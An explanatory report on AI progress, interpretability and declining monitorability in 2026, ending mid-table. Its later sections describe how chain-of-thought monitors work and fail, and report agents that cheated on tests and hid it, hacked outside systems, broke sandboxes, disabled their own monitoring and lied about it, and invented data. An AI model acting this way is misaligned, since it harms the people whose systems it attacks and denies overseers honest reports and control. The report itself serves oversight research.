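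Research judgment is perhaps the clearest weakness. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 expert-labelled pairs. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers estimated that people would reach 77%. With only 92 pairs, chance can move a score by ten points in either direction, so the best model may have been hardly better than guessing. In November, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (Wang, 2026) reported results for three newer models on the same test. Two scored near chance and the third scored below it.

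TASTE is small, covers a single field and treats the experts' labels as correct, although experts often disagree about which research is promising. But the newer models did no better on it in the same month that another model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which suggests that progress in mathematics did not extend to judging research.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Progress in mathematics was a major reason for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel to expect powerful AI sooner. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. This forecast of general intelligence implies that the models of November 2026 did not yet have it.

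In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate that Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Erdil also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. The 2030 and 2040 estimates differ partly because they are for different milestones, as AI could match every expert before it takes over all work.

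Much of the remaining disagreement depends on whether progress in mathematics is typical of progress in other fields. A few years ago models were bad at mathematics too, and people who took that as a lasting limit were wrong. Research judgment could improve just as abruptly. But developers can train a model on millions of math problems with answers that a computer checks, and nobody has a comparable supply of research proposals with known outcomes. AI research is in between, since an experiment gives a definite result but may take weeks and a lot of computing power.

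## Does emergence mean that nobody can explain how a system works?

Anyone who downloads an open model can read all its parameters and check every calculation it performs, but this does little to explain its output. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or roughly 350 billion for a model the size of GPT-3. A person doing one operation a second would need about 11,000 years to finish the first token, and still wouldn't know why the model produced that token rather than another.

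A computer can run through a model's operations in a moment, but they are hard to explain, mainly because nobody divided them into named parts, as a programmer does with ordinary software. During training, backpropagation adjusts the model's numbers until its predictions improve, and leaves no record of what any number is for. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that this lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

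People who say that nobody understands a model may have different failures in mind:

- Failing to explain: people see the model do something and can't say how it does it.
- Failing to foresee: before training, people couldn't have said that the model would be able to do it.
- Failing to notice: the model can already do it, but nobody has tried.

Progress on one doesn't guarantee progress on the others. An explanation of how a model adds numbers, for example, won't reveal that it can also break into a server. Researchers studied networks from the inside partly because they hoped to catch unnoticed abilities. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a founding paper of the field, which observed that a model's creators and users kept discovering capabilities years after the model was trained.

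### Emergence as a simpler description

In the strict sense that Krakauer and colleagues prefer, emergence should make a network easier to understand, because it brings a simpler description of the system. They write that such descriptions provide "levers for control and design". One of their examples is everyday psychology, in which people predict each other fairly well from their beliefs and desires, without knowing anything about neurons. If a language model had reorganised itself in a comparable way, an overseer could ignore its parameters.

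They are careful about whether this has happened. They use "knowledge-out" emergence to mean complicated behaviour that comes from large numbers of simple, identical parts, as in a fluid or a crystal. A language model is a "knowledge-in" system, because training adjusts each parameter separately to fit an enormous amount of human text. Such a system can have a simple high-level description, but it doesn't have to. In the extreme case, the network would just match the details of its data one by one, and no description of it would be shorter than the network itself.

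By this argument, someone who finds a model hopelessly complicated should hesitate to call it emergent in the strict sense. The argument doesn't show that today's models are understandable. Most people who worry about opacity use "emergent" in the scale sense, which doesn't imply that a simple description exists.

Even when a high-level description exists, it can fail under unusual conditions. The equations for fluids, for example, fail in very thin gases, where individual molecules start to matter. A summary of a network's normal behaviour is also most likely to fail in rare situations, which are the ones an overseer cares about most.

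### The board inside OthelloGPT

OthelloGPT is a good test case because researchers know exactly what a simple description of it would look like. The network has about 25 million parameters and learned only from lists of moves, without being given a board or the rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that tracking the position from a list of moves is hard because one move can flip discs in several directions at once.

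To find out whether the network does keep track, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's internal activity and tries to read off what is on each square. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), probes recovered the board, but only if they were complicated enough to combine the numbers in nonlinear ways. A year later, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reported that a much simpler probe works. If h is the list of numbers that makes up the network's activity, the probe just computes a weighted sum

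w · h

for each possible state of a square and picks the highest. The earlier researchers had asked whether each disc was black or white. The network's activity distinguishes discs belonging to the player about to move from the opponent's discs, which makes sense for a network that predicts moves for both sides in turn. What had looked like a tangled code was a simple one that people had been reading with the wrong labels.

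The researchers could also edit the board. When they added the right list of numbers to h, a disc changed from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position. Krakauer and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that the network uses its board. That seems a little harsh given these edits, though they can't show that the network uses nothing else. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) also recovered the board from all seven language models they trained on Othello, with accuracy of up to 99%.

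The dispute is about how the network computes the state of the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, describes many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. It found no sign of a single compact procedure but could not rule one out. Krakauer and colleagues count this against calling the board model emergent. A reader of the report replied that a bag of rules may be close to the best that a network of this design can do.

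Both sides could be right, because they are describing different levels. A fluid, too, has a simple description even though its molecules move in complicated ways. If the state of 64 squares is enough to predict which moves the network will treat as legal, then the board is a useful summary, however complicated the mechanisms that produce it. But in positions where the local rules give the wrong board, anyone relying on the summary would be misled and would have to examine the rules themselves. That is at least partly possible, since *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no questions, to find neurons that follow such rules.

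People can also miss a simple description of a system because they are looking for a different one. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a network trained on Sudoku that represents the puzzle by substructures, the groups of cells that the rules constrain. The Othello networks instead represent the board cell by cell. A researcher who had looked only for a representation of each cell in the Sudoku network might have concluded that it had no orderly representation.

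### An ability that people took apart completely

The most complete explanation of an emergent ability concerns modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, much like hours on a clock. If the limit is 113, 100 + 20 makes 7. When researchers train a small network on some of the possible sums, it first memorises them and gets nearly all the others wrong. After much more training on the same data, it starts to get the others right too. Researchers at OpenAI described this in 2022 and named it grokking.

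Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what one such network had learned in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). It converts each input into waves of a few different frequencies, combines the waves for a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score that is the sum, over those frequencies, of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is a whole number that sets the frequency. Each term reaches its maximum only when c is the correct answer. With one frequency some wrong answers would score almost as well, but they do badly on the other frequencies, so the total picks out the right one. The circles that Kantamneni and Tegmark later found in language models work on a similar principle.

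This is the strict kind of emergence, and it made the network simpler to describe, as Krakauer and colleagues would expect. While the network was memorising, the shortest description of what it had learned was roughly the list of sums. Afterwards, one line of trigonometry covered every sum, including those not in its training data.

The change was also less sudden than it appeared from the test scores. The wave method had been forming for thousands of training steps before the scores jumped, which happened once the network lost its memorised answers. Someone who had measured the right waves could have anticipated the jump, but Nanda and colleagues knew which waves to measure only because they had already analysed a fully trained network.

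The network had only one layer and a single task with unusually neat mathematics. Even so, Zhong, Liu and colleagues found in the same year that small changes to the design could produce a different method for doing the same sums. An explanation of one network therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another.

### Tracing one answer at a time

Commercial models are far larger and do thousands of things. The most detailed public attempt to explain one is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studies Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its method comes from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

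Besides attention heads, a transformer has layers of neurons, which process the information at each token. A neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and so has to represent each concept with a combination of neurons. The essay *The Story So Far* gives the example of neurons 1 and 2 together meaning "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 together meaning "chair". Anthropic's researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the neuron layers using up to 30 million "features", of which only a hundred or so are active at any token. People can usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

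For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer, and delete the parts that mattered least. They then test this explanation by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph went from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

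Before writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, the model already had features active for possible rhymes such as "rabbit", and these shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. When researchers inserted a different planned word in a sample of 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. To add 36 and 59, the model estimated the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. A model's own account is therefore not a reliable explanation of what it does.

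The tracing also showed that the model reuses abstract mechanisms in different contexts. One feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic citations, where the model had to work out the year of publication. Features that respond to the same meaning in any language made up a larger share of the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. If that trend holds generally, larger models are simpler than small ones in one respect, because one mechanism does work that would otherwise need several.

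Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published were the successes. On a smaller 18-layer model, the imitation network predicted the same next token as the original only half the time, in a test that left out the easiest tokens. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to particular tokens, although learning where to attend was the bottleneck for the abilities that Baherwani and colleagues studied.

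They wrote that their most consistent finding was "the massive complexity underlying the model's responses". They added that failing to find problems in a model with their methods would be only very modest evidence that it was safe.

### Reading the neurons directly

The detour through artificial features may have been partly unnecessary. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers gave up on neurons because they had misread the evidence. Cammarata had helped produce some of that evidence. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that both share, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an MIT Technology Review article.

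Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements developed later, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions spanning a 300-fold range in size were all broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car.

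For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model, have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata says these figures depend on how strongly a neuron must fire to count and on what qualifies as one job. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it used a different model and weaker tools, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much interpretability has improved.

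Several groups have since tested parts of the idea. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also from Goodfire, wrote short descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since most random passages have little to do with a neuron for Colorado, for example. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with the activity predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the damage that could be undone.

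In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for both a password-cracking program and a Gospel, a combination that makes sense once one sees that it adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't confirm the 90% estimate, because a neuron could still do unrelated jobs on different occasions. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons that mostly represent related concepts.

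Neurons also seem to work for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons need no more parts than those built from the artificial features that researchers commonly extract with sparse autoencoders.

Critics don't accept that any of this amounts to understanding the model. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks people can so far account for under 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's number conflicts less with Cammarata's 90% than it appears to, because Cammarata is counting neurons that people can label. A complete list of labels would still not explain how a million neurons work together to write a working exploit.

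A label can also sound convincing when it is wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They point out that most of the main interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters. The best protection is to predict the effect of a change to the network and then make the change, as researchers did in the Dallas and Othello experiments.

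### Emergence, size or unfinished research

Emergence doesn't seem to cause opacity. Grokked addition is emergent by any definition, and people understand it better than almost anything else a network does. Nobody can fully explain how large models read a passage and answer questions about it, although that ability improved smoothly with scale.

Size is a more plausible reason that a system would be hard to explain. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to prevent its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues had found a rise of that size when they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the Qwen model they tested.

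| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons needed per token | Number needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 270 million parameters | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| 27 billion parameters | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

A model with a hundred times as many parameters needed about twenty times as many neurons. In all four families of conventional models in the study, the share of neurons needed fell as the number rose, though in one family the number rose only 1.4-fold. Researchers therefore have more to explain on every token in a larger model, even if each neuron is no harder to interpret. The true number may be higher for rare skills. If a model has many separate skills, as Michaud and colleagues suppose, it could lose several uncommon ones with hardly any effect on its average loss.

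A larger network takes more work to explain, but size alone doesn't make explanation impossible, and AI can do much of the labelling. The image network was legible at every size Cammarata tried, and the Othello board appears even in networks with one layer and becomes clearer in deeper ones. Both the Othello code and the "John" neuron looked chaotic until somebody asked a better question. That is good evidence that some of today's opacity comes from immature methods, but it doesn't prove that all of it does. Better methods may not much reduce the complexity that Lindsey and colleagues found.

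Researchers may not need to explain everything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training one copy of a model to put internal activity into words and another to reconstruct the activity from those words. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed signs that the model was treating a situation as a test when its written output didn't mention this. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) reports that models have a small set of internal representations they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing. These representations are the closest thing so far to the high-level variables that Krakauer and colleagues are looking for, but the automatic processing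 might still contain something an overseer needs to know.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full understanding of a model's mechanisms and now concentrates on work that could help with safety within about 18 months. The stated reasons are about urgency, including recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems. The change therefore isn't an admission that full understanding is impossible, though it does suggest that nobody should expect it soon.

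Emergence makes abilities harder to predict and notice more than it makes them harder to explain. If an ability appears that nobody trained for, nobody has a reason to test for it or look for the neurons behind it. Tools that read a network's internals can help people find what testing misses. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined open models that had gone through "unlearning", extra training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. Someone who had only questioned those models might have thought it was gone. However, Shone and Dunlap knew which knowledge to look for, and people would not know this for an ability they didn't expect.

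## Do models become harder to oversee as they become more capable?

Overseers can catch a model misbehaving without being able to explain how it works, as long as the misbehaviour leaves traces they can read. A system's monitorability is how well people can detect its misbehaviour from its actions, reasoning text or internals. During 2026, monitorability fell on several measures, while models misbehaved less often on several others.

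### What overseers can look at

Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities for *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May 2026. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four things overseers can examine, each of which depends on how today's systems happen to work.

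| What overseers examine | What it depends on | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs | People can interpret the model's internal concepts | Models could form concepts that people don't have |
| Chains of thought | The model reasons in readable text | New designs could let it reason entirely in its internal state |
| Actions, such as running code | Harmful actions look different from ordinary ones | Tasks could become too complex for people to tell them apart |
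| Messages between agents | Agents write to each other in ordinary language | Agents could exchange or store raw numbers instead |

Taylor and colleagues consider the chain of thought the most informative thing to monitor at present. Monitoring actions works when a harmful action is plainly incriminating, such as deleting a security log, but less well when it looks like a mistake, as it might in a long computer program. Tools for reading a model's activations are a promising backup, but apart from simple ones, they are not ready for broad use in safety-critical work.

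The experts disagreed about whether designs with hidden reasoning will replace today's text-based ones. They also disagreed about whether blocking or undoing suspicious actions would be enough to prevent harm if nobody could read the reasoning behind them.

AISI judged in May that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". Taylor, the lead author, gave a personal verdict of "Not great, not terrible". But the researchers identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and concluded that it probably would without intervention. They based this forecast mainly on interviews and published research. AISI then began tracking several of the relevant properties in its tests of new models.

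### Why reasoning text helps

In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model usually reads an agent's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The method relies on models needing to work through hard problems in writing. If a harmful plan is complicated enough to need written steps, the monitor can read them.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called the ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the co-authors.

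In a test reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026), GPT-6 Astra caught 54% of the sabotage in records of other agents' work when it saw only their actions, and 99% when it could also read their reasoning. Its threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged 1.5% of innocent records. The older GPT-5.5 caught 56% and 99%, so a more capable monitor didn't make up for the missing reasoning.

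A monitor that flags everything would catch all misbehaviour and be useless. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* therefore scores monitors by

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The score is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of innocent cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0, or zero. In the sabotage test, Astra would score about 0.53 from actions alone (0.54 × 0.985) and 0.98 with the reasoning text.

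The early results were encouraging. The same OpenAI study found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, had not noticeably reduced monitorability. In March 2026 OpenAI added that models were surprisingly bad at controlling the content of their reasoning text. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but the ability declined with further training after pre-training and with longer reasoning.

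A model's reasoning text can be useful without being a complete account of its computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false explanation of how it added two numbers, but a monitor looking for sabotage needs only enough evidence to recognise it. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* warns that nobody knows how reliably such monitors catch everything that matters.

### Solving problems without writing anything down

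AISI published its measurements on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working, and measured each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* ("AI has learned 'mental arithmetic' and can dodge monitoring?", 2026) that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take longer than about 6 minutes.

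An outside estimate is broadly similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used 37 benchmarks covering science, puzzles, programming and other subjects. It estimates that the tasks Astra completes half the time without written reasoning are probably 15 to 40 minutes long, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. It also cites an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes for Astra, on mathematics alone.

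The improvement was uneven, and none of these figures is precise. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so the outside researchers had too few hard problems to find its limit. To compensate, they added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. On the short-answer tests, this lowered their central estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes.

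| Share correct without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1% | 55% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The size of the jump with Astra, released in September 2026, surprised the researchers who measure this ability. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

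Solving a problem that takes a student 40 minutes is different from planning secretly for 40 minutes. Readers disagreed about what the estimate means for safety. One thought that even four minutes of human-level planning was enough for a model to consider escaping and choose first steps that look harmless. Another replied that an hour was too little for a long campaign against competent monitors, but was alarmed by the trend.

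### How better prediction leads to less visible reasoning

In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues look for the causes. They measure pre-training progress by perplexity, which is another way of expressing loss:

perplexity = e^loss

Wang and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pre-training could solve more problems without writing down their reasoning. A perplexity of 2, which corresponds to a loss of 0.69, means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Some changes to a model's design also let it solve more problems without written reasoning.

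Developers spend enormous sums on lowering loss because it makes models more useful, and loss falls predictably with scale. If models also get better at unwritten reasoning as loss falls, developers will get models that are harder to monitor, even if they don't want them. The ability to solve hard problems without writing out the reasoning is an emergent capability in the sense that it appears with scale.

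draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers further evidence for a strong correlation and asks every leading developer to publish its own figures. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer. Such a network sends information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation before it writes each token. If that report is right, Astra's jump may owe a lot to its design, and other models might not make the same jump at the same perplexity.

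The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. Wang and colleagues found that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make models better at controlling their reasoning text. OpenAI, however, found in March that control declined with further training. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable. The outcome probably depends on what developers reward and which data they use.

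Wang and colleagues say that a model's ability to reason without writing and its control over the reasoning it writes are imperfect proxies for how easily it can be monitored. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and one that can censor its reasoning may do so only when asked. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at leaving out specified content when instructed, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. 凤凰网 (iFeng) notes that AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. OpenAI's researchers still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

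Direct tests also suggest that newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol because it has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Google DeepMind has reported a similar decline for Gemini 4 Argon. AISI and OpenAI found that recent models can sometimes evade monitors in tests that instruct them to. OpenAI has not seen Astra hide messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

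The decline led to a public argument when Astra came out. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that people on both sides, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written Korbak et al. (2025). The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who by then worked at OpenAI, was "deeply worried" and wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the method will very probably be unable to do the job OpenAI now gives it.

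### What agents did in 2026

There was little misbehaviour to monitor in December 2025, when the UK government said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests.

By July 2026 AISI had tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). One model faced a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. It ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage. It also says its counts of cheating are minimums, because its monitor may have missed some cases.

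The same month, OpenAI disclosed that one of its systems had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. AISI then had its own incident, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had given agents internet access for a cyber test, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had restricted that access and begun monitoring tests as they ran.

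In September OpenAI began publishing reports on misbehaviour it had found in its models. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) describes the first six, all from training or testing. An unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to disregard its normal constraints. An agent had worked out an answer but needed an online source for it, so it uploaded a file to the public internet, without asking the user, to cite as the source. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model told itself to invent missing data.

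By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

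In two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence, with the agents trying too hard to finish their tasks. OpenAI also said it had no satisfying explanation. The company has complete access to the models and their records, so its inability to explain the behavior satisfactorily is a clear example of opacity.

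These incidents don't show that monitoring has stopped working. Somebody noticed each of them. When OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their records or weaken monitoring, their reasoning text still showed what they were doing. METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

However, a list of detected cases can't show how many others went undetected. It can't give a rate of misbehaviour either, because OpenAI's agents did far more work in 2026 than before, with more access to outside systems. The company also decides what to publish. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, welcomed the new disclosures but noted that the process was internal and voluntary.

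### Better behaviour in newer models

Several measures of behaviour improved over the same months. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what an agent can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, scored 3.3%, so the improvement was not limited to one model.

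In OpenAI's simulations of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra also resisted 99.79% of malicious instructions hidden in outside material, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor, so it failed about one eighteenth as often. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

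AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is less reassuring, reporting that Astra took unauthorised actions in simulated cyber tests more often than Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity. OpenAI simulated everyday programming, while AISI gave the model tasks that already involved attacking computers. AISI's and OpenAI's results could both be right, because a model's behaviour can improve in most of its work and still get worse in one dangerous part of it.

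Flag counts also become a less reliable measure of misbehavior when monitorability falls. Suppose one model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor catches 90% of cases, while its successor misbehaves 50 times and the monitor catches 70%. Flags fall from 90 to 35, which suggests a large improvement, but undetected cases rise from 10 to 15. Nobody knows whether the real figures for Astra follow this pattern, but a fall in flags can't rule it out. Mills (2026) likewise suggests in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time.

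Greater capability can also help oversight, since capable models serve as monitors. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra detected 73% of cases in which an agent had deliberately underperformed, compared with 18% for GPT-5.5 at the same rate of false alarms. Astra was no better than GPT-5.5 at spotting sabotage from actions alone, and it did worse on a test for poisoned training data (53% against 66%), though that test had only 36 examples.

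Developers may also be able to train monitorability back into a model. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning text for being informative about the model's own output. One way to express how informative a text is would be

log [p(output, given the reasoning) / p(output)]

averaged over many examples, where both probabilities take the question as known. If reading the reasoning raises the probability of the answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The method doesn't train the model against a monitor, which matters because that could teach a model to please the monitor without changing its behaviour.

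The researchers tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable in different ways, for example because earlier training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three, which is good evidence that a decline can be reversed. The evidence is weaker for a model like Astra, which can solve many problems without writing out any reasoning. Also, text that predicts a model's answer well does not necessarily show why the model gave it.

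In December, AISI still considered monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it saw no sign that the decline would reverse on its own. AISI had already said in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress in capability had outpaced several of the practices developers use for oversight.

### When a model suspects a test

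Most of the evidence for better behaviour comes from tests, and models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In a pre-release AISI test, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

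The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a much lower figure from an earlier Anthropic finding, that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, so the difference between them doesn't measure a trend. A high figure may also mean that the test is unrealistic, and a model can wonder whether it is being tested without changing its behavior.

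If suspicion does change behaviour, though, a test loses most of its statistical value. Suppose a model behaves perfectly in 1,000 test episodes. If it never suspected a test, an overseer could be 95% confident that its true failure rate in similar situations was below about 0.3%. If it suspected a test in 96% of the episodes, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the limit rises to about 7%. Running more episodes of the same kind lowers that limit slowly, because only one in 25 adds much evidence about unsuspecting behaviour.

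A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. An agent that has recognised a simulation may attack a simulated company because it knows that nobody will be hurt. That could explain some of Astra's behaviour in AISI's simulations, although the incidents with real victims show that agents don't always know or care whether a target is real.

The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, still provide meaningful evidence. OpenAI added a warning to Astra's system card a few days after its release, saying that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Mythos 5.2 broke out of its sandbox in only 3.1% of scenarios, but Anthropic says that it voiced suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and that this makes its real-world behaviour harder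 to predict.

Overseers detect much of this suspicion by reading the chain of thought, so their counts will become less reliable as models write down less of their reasoning. OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. Researchers found unspoken suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 by reading its internal activity, and the same tools might detect some of the suspicion that models don't write down.

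## Can both readings be true, and who holds which?

GPT-6 Astra solved harder problems than earlier models and was also harder to monitor, so supporters of both readings can cite it. A person can accept both readings, one or neither, because the progress reading is about what a system can do and the opacity reading is about how well people understand and oversee it.

| Position | Closest holders | How well they fit |
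|---|---|---|
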